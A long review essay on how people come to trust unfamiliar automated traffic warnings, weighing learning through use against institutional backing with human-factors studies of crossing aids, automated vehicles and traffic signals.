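# Trust in unfamiliar automated warnings in traffic, and how familiarity and institutional backing change it

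## What it means to trust a warning and to rely on it

Automated warnings in traffic are signals a machine gives when its sensors or calculations indicate danger. For example, a car beeps when it closes too fast on the vehicle ahead, or a wristband vibrates when its wearer is about to step out in front of a car. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have studied since the 1980s when people trust such systems and when they act on them. Much of the confusion in the field comes from treating these separate questions as one.

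In the University of Iowa's *Would you trust a warning sent by a car?*, a pedestrian called Anna walks towards a virtual street with a phone in her hand. The screen shows how many seconds remain until she can safely begin to cross, and the number drops from 7 to 6. Anna has to decide how much to trust it. At an ordinary traffic light, she would walk when the signal changed and hardly think about it, although she understands the electronics in the pole no better than those in her phone. If the two devices are right equally often, accuracy can't explain why she treats them differently.

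New aids get a mixed reception. *A vibrotactile wristband to help older pedestrians make safer street-crossing decisions* reports a study in which 57 people, most of them over 60, crossed a simulated two-way street with and without a vibrating wristband. With the wristband, fewer of their decisions ended in a collision, and they called it useful. Yet on average their responses matched its advice only 51.6% of the time.

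### Trust and reliance

The usual starting point is the definition in *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal under "uncertainty and vulnerability". A pedestrian's goal is to cross the road unhurt, so trusting a crossing aid means expecting it to protect her when she is unsure of the traffic and could come to harm. This trust matters little on an empty road with a clear view both ways.

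Reliance is acting on what a system indicates. Lee and See connect trust to reliance using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. People may not use a system they trust because they are too busy, find it too much effort, or think they can do better themselves. A pedestrian who trusts her phone may still leave it in her bag, and one who is late may step out on his phone's signal even though he distrusts it. Some researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as being vulnerable. Lee and See object that such definitions confuse trust with everything else that affects behaviour.

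*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* argues for working with behaviour alone, at least for prediction. An observer can count how often a driver brakes at an alarm without guessing at the driver's state of mind, but the counts can mislead about causes. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Road-Crossing Guidance Smartphone Application Study Suggests Using Permissive Alerts* (2022), a summary of an Iowa experiment with 66 people aged 65 to 84, notes that alerts could be ineffective when they came very close to the moment a participant started to move. In the data, such a person looks like someone who ignored the phone, though they may not have distrusted it.

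### Too much, too little, and calibrated

Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its reliability justifies, usually by no longer checking for oneself. Under-reliance means ignoring or overriding a system that would have improved the decision. The older terms are misuse and disuse. Lee and See illustrate over-reliance with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of under-reliance is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

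Calibrated trust lies between these errors. It matches the system's capability, so the right amount of trust depends on the system. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Points above the line represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust separates a more capable system from a less capable one. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or only to the system as a whole.

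Suppose a crossing aid detects nearly every car in daylight but misses one in five in heavy rain. A pedestrian who trusts it moderately in all weather may have the right level of trust on average, but too little in daylight and too much in heavy rain.

In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) propose a rule of thumb for surveys that treats moderate to high trust as healthy and the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. The rule is based on 938 people's reactions to short videos about police facial recognition and biometric payment, and it seems sensible for systems like those. It fits a traffic light less well, because if a signal is hardly ever wrong, near-complete trust in it falls on Lee and See's diagonal, where trust matches what the system can do.

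Wiczorek and Meyer's (2019) *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* suggests that the same kind of person may rely too little on a good aid and too much on a poor one. Eighty students judged from pictures whether products were faulty, first alone and then with a red or green cue from an automated aid. The cue was right 90% of the time for half of them and 70% for the other half, and the task was designed so that unaided accuracy would fall in between. The students made too little use of the better aid, but let the worse one sway them even though it was less accurate than they were. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right helped those with the better aid, but did not reduce reliance on the worse one. Students who trusted the aid more also relied on it more, while confidence in their own judgement had no effect on reliance. Wiczorek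 and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate and share the work with it, more or less regardless of how good it is.

### Signals, silence and the four outcomes

A warning system can influence people even when it gives no warning. Warning researchers call acting on a signal "compliance", as when a driver brakes at a collision alarm. They call it "reliance" when people take silence to mean that there is no hazard, as when a driver looks down at the radio because no alarm has sounded. The distinction comes from Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, which gives the example of a cockpit light that warns a pilot of ice in the carburettor. Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, which can easily confuse people who read both literatures.

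At any moment there either is a hazard or there isn't, and the system either warns or stays silent. That makes four outcomes.

| | Hazard present | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit: the alarm sounds and a child is stepping into the road | False alarm: the alarm sounds and the road is clear |
| **No warning** | Miss: a child steps into the road and no alarm sounds | Correct silence: the road is clear and no alarm sounds |

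False alarms often have ordinary causes. *Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians' road crossing* describes an early prototype, mounted on a walking frame, in which trees and other people set off false alarms. A hit can also come too late to be useful, which the table doesn't show. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, played beeps to 46 young drivers who were looking for hazards in dashcam clips. When the beep came half a second before the hazard began to develop, the drivers located the hazard on average 77 milliseconds after its onset, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beep and the onset coincided.

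Two rates summarise how good a system is. The hit rate is the share of hazards that set off a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless situations that do. Signal detection theory combines them into a single measure of sensitivity,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A designer who lowers the alarm threshold gets fewer misses and more false alarms, and only a higher d′ reduces both. Wiczorek and Meyer's better aid had a d′ of 2.6.

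Neither rate gives the chance that a particular warning is right, because that also depends on how common hazards are. Song and Wolfe point out that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings will correspond to a near-collision. In a made-up example, 100 of 100,000 road situations are hazardous, and a very accurate system (d′ of about 4.7) catches 99% of the hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of the harmless situations. It produces 99 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so any given warning is right about one time in eleven. When it stays silent, it is wrong about once in 99,000 cases. A well-calibrated driver would trust this system's silence far more than its warnings, but would still look up at each warning, because a one-in-eleven chance of a hazard is high enough to justify checking.

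But a system with a dead battery would also be silent, and in the same 100,000 situations its silence would be right 99.9% of the time. Months of driving without a warning are therefore weak evidence that a warning system works.

### Warnings, permissions and right of way

A warning indicates that a hazard is present, while a permission, such as "safe to cross" on a phone, indicates that it is safe to go. With a warning system, a silent phone suggests that the road is clear, so a sensor failure can lead someone to step into traffic. With a permission system, silence means "wait", so the same failure only keeps the pedestrian on the kerb. The dangerous error in a permission system is giving permission while a car is coming, which is another form of missed hazard.

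People also respond differently to permissions and warnings. In *Determining the effect of smartphone alerts and warnings on the street-crossing behavior*, Malik, Di Napoli Parr and colleagues (2021) had younger and older adults physically cross a virtual street with a phone that gave permissions, warnings or nothing. Both age groups were very likely to follow the permissions, even into smaller gaps between cars than they would normally have taken. Participants found the warnings useful but annoying, and the older group often disregarded them, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. One plausible reason is that pedestrians can cross sooner if they follow a permission but have to wait if they follow a warning.

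These participants readily followed an app that was new to them, which suggests that people do not always hesitate over unfamiliar things. But the virtual cars could not injure them, so the experiment largely lacked the vulnerability that Lee and See include in their definition of trust.

A traffic light also gives permission to cross, but unlike the phone, it requires cars to stop. The phone only forecasts a gap in traffic, and the drivers may not know about the forecast. *Chapter 4I. Pedestrian Control Features* of the US manual on traffic signals requires a steady red for cross traffic while the walking-person symbol is lit, through the flashing hand that follows, and then for at least two seconds of steady hand. This right-of-way signal binds drivers as well as the pedestrian reading it, and its reliability depends more on drivers' obedience than on anyone's ability to predict traffic.

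Even this protection is incomplete. In the manual's 2009 edition, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) defined the walking-person symbol as permission to start crossing, "possibly in conflict with turning vehicles". Under the current chapter, engineers may add animated eyes to the signal to prompt pedestrians to look for vehicles.

### Crossing in front of automated vehicles

Much of the experimental work on these questions now concerns pedestrians and automated vehicles. When a human drives, a pedestrian can look for a nod or a wave. Without a driver, she has only motion cues (the vehicle's speed, distance and braking), which she can see for herself. Designers have tried to fill the gap with external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), which are lights, symbols or text on the vehicle. *Evaluating the Impact of Warning Modalities and False Alarms* (Alyamani, Yang and colleagues, 2024)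 describes these displays as indicating the vehicle's intent and whether it has detected the pedestrian. They are close to ideal for experiments because they are new to nearly everyone and, in virtual reality, can contradict the vehicle's motion without putting anybody in danger.

*Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) says a pedestrian must be confident that the vehicle will detect her, interpret her intention to cross, stop, and stay stopped until she is across. It measures trust by how comfortable a person would feel if they, or someone they love, crossed in front of the vehicle. This is closer to a feeling than Lee and See's view of trust as an expectation of help, and scores from the two approaches may differ.

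*Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a virtual-reality experiment by Bindschädel and colleagues, in which 51 participants crossed earlier and felt safer when automated vehicles had external displays. When only some of the vehicles had displays, participants grew more cautious towards the rest. They seem to have read a missing display as a bad sign, unlike a driver who assumes the road is clear because the dashboard shows no warning.

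### Before and after first use

In a 2015 review of 127 studies of people working with automated systems, Hoff and Bashir sort the variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. Situational trust varies with the circumstances, so a pedestrian may trust the same phone differently on a quiet street and at a busy junction. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system.

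*More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) divides learned trust into initial trust, which rests on information from before the first encounter, and dynamic trust, which changes with the system's actual behaviour. In the study, a humanoid household robot approached people twice, and the results supported treating the two kinds of trust as distinct but connected. People's general propensity to trust automation influenced their initial trust, partly through how anxious they felt. To track how trust changes during use, *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) measured it repeatedly within a single simulated automated drive, in which some participants experienced a malfunction and others did not.

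Before people first use a system, they have no record of its performance. Lee and See argue that trust can then rest on the system's purpose, and they cite an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of what the automation was for trusted it highly from the start. Experience with similar systems also carries over. In another study they cite, pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. Familiarity in this broad sense is what a person has learned from earlier encounters with a signal or something like it.

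Anna's trust in the phone's warning rests on her disposition, the situation and perhaps a few instructions. Her trust in the traffic light also draws on years of crossings. The light has institutional backing too: law, common standards, public maintenance and an answerable authority. It is an established system, meaning that it has such backing and nearly everyone knows and uses it. Because a traffic light is both familiar and institutionally backed, comparing it with a new phone app can't show which of the two explains a difference in trust.

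One view is that people come to trust a signal only after they have seen it repeatedly and found it right. Another is that trust comes from institutional backing, which lets a person trust a signal in a town she has never visited (Lee and See discuss this as institution-based trust). A third view, which is more advice than explanation, is that people should keep relying on their own perception and use any signal, old or new, in addition to looking.

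## The view that trust must be earned through use

The simplest explanation for Anna's hesitation is that she has little experience with the phone's countdown. She has seen traffic lights work thousands of times, but has watched the phone count down to a gap in traffic perhaps twice. If her trust depends on how well she has seen each system work, the difference between her trust in the phone and her trust in the light should shrink with every crossing.

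Starting with low trust is also sensible. Anna would wait only a few extra seconds if she ignored a reliable phone, but she might step in front of a car if she followed an unreliable one. Someone who knows nothing about a device therefore does well to watch it for a while before relying on it. Apparent under-reliance in the first weeks may be reasonable caution.

### How the learning works

Kraus and colleagues describe the process as a feedback loop. Before first using the phone, Anna forms an expectation of it from advertising, instructions and devices she already knows. Then she uses it. It indicates a gap in traffic, and she looks up and sees that no car is coming. She compares this with what she expected and revises her opinion of the phone. Her new opinion changes what she does at the next crossing, such as how long she checks the road, and that affects what she can observe there.

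Some arithmetic makes this more concrete. Suppose Anna has no idea how often the phone is wrong and considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After n signals, f of them wrong, her best estimate of the failure rate is

(f + 1) / (n + 2),

which statisticians call Laplace's rule of succession. Before the first signal the estimate is 50%. After 18 correct signals it is 1/20, or 5%. If the nineteenth signal is wrong, it jumps to 2/21, or nearly 10%, and she needs 19 more correct signals to get back to 5%. The eighteenth correct signal, by comparison, only lowered it from 5.3% to 5%.

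People's trust is lopsided in the same way. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), which tracked trust from moment to moment, found that an automated system's failures changed people's trust more than its successes did. By Anna's arithmetic, that is good reasoning. The study also found two influences that are harder to defend. One was outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by whether it was sound. For example, a pedestrian who crosses safely on a bad signal may give the phone credit it does not deserve. The other was a contrast effect, in which people judge an event against what came just before it.

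### Muir and Moray's pasteurisation plant

The best-known experiments on this learning used a simulated dairy. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, studied how operators came to trust an automatic pump and when they chose to run it by hand. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, describes the set-up and repeats it with a rebuilt version of the simulated plant. Raw milk flowed from a vat through a heater. In the rebuilt version, milk between 70 and 85 °C counted as pasteurised, colder milk was recirculated, and hotter milk was discarded. The operators tried to pasteurise as much milk as they could.

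Muir and Moray's operators were six male engineering students. The pump delivered exactly the flow they requested, was off by a constant amount, or was off by a randomly varying amount. The display of its flow rate could also be exact or have either kind of error. This gave nine versions of the plant, and the students ran each version four times.

The students' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even an error that made no difference to the plant's overall performance. According to Jieun Lee, trust grew over the four runs when the pump was exact or had a constant error, but not when the error was random. This fits the learning view well, because an operator can learn to correct for a pump that always delivers 10% too much.

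Yet Muir and Moray concluded that trust "changed very little with experience, with a few notable exceptions". The students had already trained on the plant for several sessions, so much of their learning may have happened before the experiment. The effect was also small in Jieun Lee's replication. Among the nine of twelve students whose data were usable, average trust in the exact pump rose from 77.5 on the first run to 81.7 on the fourth, on a 100-point scale. This time, trust in the randomly varying pump also rose, from 76.9 to 80.4. The statistical evidence for a rise with the exact pump is mixed. A comparison of the first and last runs favoured a rise by about 22 to 1, while a test across all four runs favoured no change by 4 to 1.

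Another result fits the view less well. Muir had predicted, from research on trust between people, that operators would first trust a machine because its actions were predictable, then because it seemed dependable in general, and finally out of faith that it would cope with situations they had not seen. Muir and Moray found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of trust at the start. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor throughout. The ratings correlate so strongly, and the samples are so small, that the ranking may be unreliable. But if early trust is largely faith, people place some trust in a machine before its performance has earned it.

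The experiments also suggest that operators can stop learning whether their trust is justified. Muir and Moray's operators used automation they trusted, took over by hand when they distrusted it, and monitored it less the more they trusted it. An operator who switches off the automatic pump gets no further evidence about it, even if somebody repairs it. An operator who trusts the pump completely may stop monitoring it and miss a fault that should have lowered that trust.

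John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four more experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. The effect of a fault on trust was spread over several trials, which suggests that people revise their trust gradually. Trust combined with self-confidence and each operator's personal bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the automatic controllers. So even a well-earned trust in the machine was only part of the decision. (Wiczorek and Meyer found no such role for self-confidence.)

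In Muir and Moray's plant, distrust was fairly specific. It spread from one function of a component to another function of the same component, but not to independent components or to other systems. If this holds on the road, a bad experience with one crossing app should not reduce Anna's trust in traffic lights.

### A malfunction during a first drive

Kraus and colleagues ran two driving-simulator experiments on how trust changes when people first use an automated car. In the first, 31 people with an average age of 24 played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway. The car overtook other vehicles seven times, and participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each manoeuvre. Among the 15 people whose car had no malfunction, average trust rose from 4.88 at the start to 5.72 after the last manoeuvre.

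For the other 16, the car malfunctioned halfway through and went into a "safe mode" that stopped it at the side of the road. Their trust dropped at once but had recovered by the next rating. A second experiment with 47 people repeated the test and added groups who were told beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors. These groups also experienced a malfunction and the safe mode in a practice drive.

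| Group | Before malfunction | Just after | One manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, no explanation | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, explained beforehand | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The explanation seems to have prevented most of the dip without significantly lowering people's trust at the start. However, the groups with a malfunction had only 11 and 12 members, and participants received the explanation together with practice. Practice alone probably wasn't enough, because participants in the first experiment had also experienced an unexplained malfunction in their practice drive, and their trust still fell.

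By the end of the first experiment, people who had experienced the malfunction trusted the car about as much as those who hadn't (5.99 against 5.72, a difference well within chance). If they had only been counting successes and failures, as in Laplace's rule, they should have trusted it less. They may also have learned that when this car fails, it pulls over and nobody gets hurt. People wouldn't get that reassurance from a phone that wrongly indicates a gap in traffic.

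Trust did not always recover, either. Everyone in the first experiment also had to take the wheel twice when the car reached its limits. Trust dipped after the first take-over and then recovered. It fell again after the second, at the end of the drive, and had not recovered by the final rating.

### First drives and first crossings

Trust also rises quickly on real roads, where a failure could injure someone. In *Acceptance and Trust*, Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023) had 30 people drive a Mercedes-Benz with Drive Pilot on a German motorway. This system drives the car in slow traffic at up to 60 km/h and lets drivers do other things as long as they can take back control when the car signals. None had driven with such a system before. They each switched it on about five times, for about three minutes at a time, and their average trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 out of 7.

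Afterwards they also rated their own eyes as less important for controlling the car (5.23 out of 7, down from 6.23). All of them felt safe, but ten first needed a short time to get used to the system, and nine still felt they had to monitor it. They could not always tell why the system had switched itself off or did not start. The study had no comparison group. Most participants were already keen on technology, so other drivers might take longer to accept the system.

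Use seems to change people's trust in the particular system rather than their trust in automation generally. In *TRUCE-AV* (Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues, 2025), 31 people took two automated drives of 11 to 12 minutes in a simulator, and their general tendency to trust automation rose only from 3.24 to 3.37 out of 5. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) found that trust rose within a single session. It cites earlier work in which trust in adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, tended to settle after about five trips.

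There is less evidence from pedestrians, but it supports the same view. Hochman, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020), in *Pedestrians’ Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle’s Intent to Stop*, showed 20 people simulated street scenes with an automated vehicle that had an external display. Participants tended to look at the display before deciding whether to cross, but they did not necessarily follow it, and they tended to hesitate when they did. Their decisions showed a learning effect. In *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020), nine of 19 participants rode in the automated vehicle before they met it as pedestrians. The paper links this experience to greater confidence when crossing.

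People sometimes trust an automated system before they have used it enough to judge its track record. Yue, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces*, had 18 people walk among small automated vehicles in virtual reality. Participants trusted the vehicles more when their intended paths were projected onto the ground than when there were no projections, although each condition lasted only about three minutes. This was probably because they could see where each vehicle was about to go. But some said that getting used to the projections could make them more confident, which fits the view that trust is earned through use.

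The clearest counterexample comes from interviews with blind and low-vision people in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025). They said they trust taxi drivers, support workers and strangers every day, and several found the idea of a driverless car less foreign for that reason. They described starting with a kind of faith in the vehicle, partly out of necessity, since they would rarely go anywhere if they waited for every driver to build up a record. A defender of the learning view could reply that these passengers have had years of practice at being driven by people they can't check on, and that they also lose confidence after bad experiences. Still, that practice was with human drivers, and they trusted the new vehicle before they had any evidence about it.

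### What a run of correct signals can show

People's trust may rise with use without the use justifying it. Suppose a signal is wrong with probability p each time, independently of all the other times. The chance of n correct signals in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long run of correct signals is unlikely, so a long run is evidence that p is low. By the usual convention, Anna can rule out any failure rate that would produce her run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate she cannot rule out:

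p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n.

| Correct signals, no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

After 18 correct signals, Anna's best guess under Laplace's rule is a failure rate of 5%, but 15% would still be compatible with what she has seen. Drivers who use Drive Pilot five times without a dangerous failure can rule out only failure rates above 45% per use. In Schwindt-Drews and colleagues' study, participants' trust rose by more than a point after about that much experience. Much of what they learned was probably how the system worked and how it felt to use, since they also found it easier to use than they had expected.

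Anna needs about 30,000 correct signals in a row to show that a crossing aid fails less than once in 10,000 signals. At four crossings a day, that takes over twenty years. If one signal is wrong, she needs about 47,000 in all. One failure in 10,000 is not a demanding standard, because it would still give her a wrong signal about every seven years.

In practice, her evidence is weaker than this. A correct signal on an empty road is weak evidence because a broken system might have given the same signal. If a car is close enough to matter at only one crossing in ten, she needs ten times as many crossings to get the same evidence. Failures also tend to cluster, so a summer of correct signals is poor evidence of how the system will perform in the first heavy snow. A software update may leave her with a different system from the one she tested. Finally, she only learns whether a signal was right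 if she checks the road herself, and people check less as their trust grows.

Personal use therefore can't justify the trust that a safety system with rare failures needs, but it is much better at exposing bad systems. A phone that is wrong one time in five has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 18 signals, so a few days of careful use would probably reveal that it is unreliable. Low initial trust is a sensible way to screen out such devices.

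The same arithmetic applies to the traffic light. Suppose Anna has crossed at lights 10,000 times and never had a wrong signal. Her record is still consistent with a failure rate of three in every 10,000 crossings. If she is right to cross at a green light with little thought, she must have reasons beyond her own experience.

### Learning from other people's experience

Defenders of the view can answer that people are able to pool their experience. If a thousand people each receive 30 signals, they have 30,000 between them to learn from, and a city's pedestrians could receive that many in a day. Hoff and Bashir's account of trust allows for this because, as Jieun Lee explains, it includes a system's reputation among the things that shape trust before first use. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues cite research suggesting that inexperienced people may be especially open to other people's opinions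 of automated vehicles, and that media reports of accidents also affect trust.

Under Laplace's rule, other people's experience changes Anna's starting estimate of the failure rate. If she learns that others have received 9,998 correct signals and no failures, and counts those signals as her own, her estimate is 1 in 10,000 before she first uses the phone. Eighteen correct signals of her own lower it only to 1 in 10,018, so she has still learned from experience, but almost entirely from other people's.

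Near-misses also help, because they are more common than accidents. The phone might, for example, give 100 permissions that are slightly late or leave an uncomfortably small gap for every one that would put a pedestrian in front of a car. If Anna sees none of these smaller errors in 299 crossings, she can rule out a rate above 1 in 100 for them, and therefore a rate above 1 in 10,000 for the dangerous errors. At four crossings a day, that takes about two and a half months instead of twenty years. But she has to notice the small errors and know how many occur for each dangerous one, which she could hardly work out for herself.

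Other people's experience also has gaps. News reports cover crashes but rarely uneventful trips, so readers learn that failures happen but not how often. Friends mostly pass on what was memorable. A published record can do better if somebody counts all the signals and all the failures, including those that embarrass the manufacturer, and separates the results by software version. Anna can't check any of this from the kerb, so she has to trust whoever compiled the record in order to use it.

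## The view that trust comes from institutional backing

When Anna steps off the kerb at a green light, she relies on people she has never met. Engineers timed the signal, a road authority pays for its upkeep, and the law requires drivers to stop. According to the institutional view, she crosses with so little thought because she trusts these arrangements, and her own experience with the signal matters much less. This would explain how she can reasonably trust a light more than her past crossings alone would justify.

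### Structural assurance and situational normality

The theory comes from research on organisations. In *Initial trust formation in new organizational relationships*, McKnight, Cummings and Chervany (1998) wanted to explain how two parties can trust each other quite highly from the start, when they should have very little trust if it grew only with experience. Part of the answer is institution-based trust, which is confidence that things will go well because of the setting, whoever the other party is.

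Trust from institutional backing has two parts, structural assurance and situational normality. Structural assurance is the belief that success is likely because promises, contracts, regulations or guarantees are in place. Situational normality is the belief that success is likely because the situation is normal and well ordered. *Trust and its Impersonal Nature* (Kosonen, Blomqvist and Ellonen, 2008) describes situational normality as a sense that "everything seems to be in proper order".

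At a crossing, Anna has structural assurance if she believes that drivers must stop at red, that a crew repairs broken signals, and that someone is held responsible if the lights fail. She has situational normality if the signal stands on its usual pole, the cars are slowing down and other people are starting to walk. Either can be present without the other. If a signal hangs at an angle and flickers after a storm, drivers are still legally required to obey it, but Anna would hesitate. If a prankster put up a convincing fake, the crossing would look normal and she would probably cross, even though no institution backed the signal.

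The fake signal would work because both parts of the theory are beliefs, and people can hold them about a signal that has no institutional backing. Few pedestrians could name the manual that governs their local crossing, so much of what they believe about its backing must come from how it looks and from growing up with similar signals.

McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009), in *Trust in Technology*, extend the theory from trust in people to trust in machines. They argue that people can trust a machine, despite the objection that it has no will and can't betray anyone, because someone who crosses a bridge depends on it to hold, whatever they think about its intentions. In their version of the theory, structural assurance is the belief that guarantees, support or other safeguards exist for a general type of technology, and situational normality is feeling comfortable with that type.

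This second definition is hard to tell apart from familiarity. Someone who feels comfortable with traffic lights in general has nearly always used a lot of them, so a defender of the learning view could accept this half of the theory without changing their view. *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping* avoids some of the overlap by listing familiarity, structural assurance and situational normality as separate sources of trust. Structural assurance is the half of the theory that competes with the learning view.

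Some evidence for this view comes from commerce. In *An empirical examination of initial trust in mobile banking*, Zhou (2011) found from a questionnaire that structural assurance and information quality were the main factors in people's initial trust. But a road authority can't undo a collision the way a bank can refund a customer, so a guarantee is useful to pedestrians mostly because an authority that expects to be blamed for a broken signal has a reason to fix it before anyone is hurt.

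### A traffic signal and an aggressive car

In the best-known road experiment on this question, *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019) at the University of Michigan had 30 people, 28 of them students, walk through a virtual city on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. They had to carry three numbered balls across a street, one at a time, which took six crossings. The task was partly meant to keep them from realising that the researchers were mainly interested in how they crossed.

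Cars with nobody inside approached in two lanes at 35 mph. A defensive car reacted to a pedestrian from 50 metres away, slowed down while she was still waiting, and stopped three metres short of her. An aggressive car kept its speed until she stepped into its lane, reacted only within ten metres of her, and stopped one metre away. A third style was between these two. Each participant encountered all three styles, with and without a traffic signal at the crossing, and rated their trust in the cars from 1 to 7 after each combination.

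The signal raised trust by 0.53 points when perceived aggression was held constant. Each extra point of perceived aggression, also on a seven-point scale, lowered trust by 0.17 points. Participants rated the aggressive cars 1.57 points more aggressive than the defensive ones, so by this estimate aggressive driving lowered trust by about 0.27 points, half the size of the signal's effect.

The signal also weakened the effect of aggressive driving. In the full statistical model, the coefficient for perceived aggression was −1.08 and the one for aggression combined with a signal was +0.40, so the signal offset only part of the effect. The paper's conclusion that trust at signalised crossings was "unaffected" by how the cars drove is therefore a little too strong.

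In the University of Michigan Robotics Institute's *How can pedestrians trust autonomous vehicles*, X. Jessie Yang, one of the researchers, attributes the result to pedestrians seeing the signal as "a higher authority" and expecting the cars to obey it. Robert (2020), another member of the team, similarly concludes in *Linking self-driving cars to traffic signals might help pedestrians* that people's trust in traffic lights outweighs their worries about self-driving cars.

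The experiment doesn't establish this. The virtual cars did stop at red, and participants could see them do so. Participants could therefore use the signal to predict when even an aggressive car would stop, which would be useful whoever provided the signal. A home-made lamp that lit up whenever the cars were about to stop might have had the same effect. Jayaraman and colleagues based their predictions mainly on information, arguing that the better a pedestrian can predict a car, the more she should trust it. They treated the signal's authority as a reason to expect cars to follow it, but they didn't test a signal that gave the same information without official status.

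The eye-tracking data also complicate Robert's description of pedestrians who focused on the light. On average, participants spent 18.7% of the time looking at approaching cars, 3.6% looking at the pedestrian signal and 0.6% looking at the vehicles' light. This doesn't show that they ignored the light, since a glance is enough to read it, but they didn't base their decision on it alone.

Unlike most studies of the institutional view, this one measured what people did as well as what they said. Participants who trusted the cars more crossed closer to them and spent more time crossing against the signal or outside the crosswalk. They also tended to look less at oncoming cars while crossing, at least when the cars drove normally or aggressively. However, they waited longer at the kerb, which the researchers had not expected, and trust was unrelated to walking speed. Using waiting time to infer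 trust would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from using distance.

Observations on real streets mostly show that signals change behaviour. Jayaraman and colleagues cite a study of one junction where pedestrians accepted shorter gaps and crossed closer to vehicles after a traffic signal was installed. They also cite a contrary study in which people were more distracted at crossings without signals. Neither comparison separates the effect of institutional backing from that of familiarity, because even a newly installed traffic light is of a kind everybody knows.

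### A push button and augmented-reality glasses

*Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle—Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to Anna's choice between the light and the phone. The study compared an ordinary pedestrian push button with augmented-reality glasses, which overlay computer graphics on the wearer's view of the street. The 24 participants were students and young professionals in Ho Chi Minh City, aged 18 to 34, and the whole street was virtual.

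Automated cars drove past in both directions, too close together for anyone to cross unless the cars stopped. In one condition, the participant pressed a button modelled on the ones in the city, at a crossing with traffic lights and zebra stripes. In the other three, she tapped the side of her glasses to send the cars a request to stop. The glasses then showed her a moving green zebra crossing, a green overlay on each car that was giving way, or both. The researchers kept the cars' speed, braking and spacing the same in all four conditions.

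| Crossing aid | Trust (1–7) | Distrust (1–7) | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push button | 5.83 | 1.85 | 8 |
| Glasses, zebra crossing and overlays | 5.52 | 1.99 | 13 |
| Glasses, zebra crossing only | 5.02 | 2.32 | 2 |
| Glasses, overlays only | 4.82 | 2.60 | 1 |

The established system came out on top for trust, as the institutional view predicts. Its lead over the two simpler displays was statistically significant, but its lead over the combined display was not. With so few people, that doesn't show that the two were equally trusted. Still, the gap between the best and worst glasses (0.70) was more than twice the gap between the best glasses and the button (0.31), although all three displays were equally new and equally unofficial. Design seems to have made up much of the ground. (The overlays may have scored too low, because some participants didn't notice the cars turning green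 and thought they had been green all along.)

More people also ranked the combined display first than ranked the button first. Evidently, they could trust one aid slightly more and still prefer another, and some simply found the glasses exciting.

The interviews are the most useful part of the study for the institutional view. Three participants thought personal devices were worse than public infrastructure on liability, and two thought so on maintenance. One pointed out that the button belongs to the government, so if something went wrong "we can find somebody to blame". Another believed that somebody would take good care of a public system. The participants had just used both kinds of aid, and these comments are close to textbook statements of structural assurance.

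But more participants talked about habit. Ten described the button as highly familiar, eight connected this with past experience, and seven said they needed more practice with the glasses to tell whether the glasses were reliable. One participant said of the button, "I feel safer because it's something that I'm used to", and immediately added that it felt guaranteed. That participant may not have been able to say which reason mattered more. We can't tell from the counts either, because people mention what comes to mind, and habit is easier to notice in oneself than confidence in a maintenance department.

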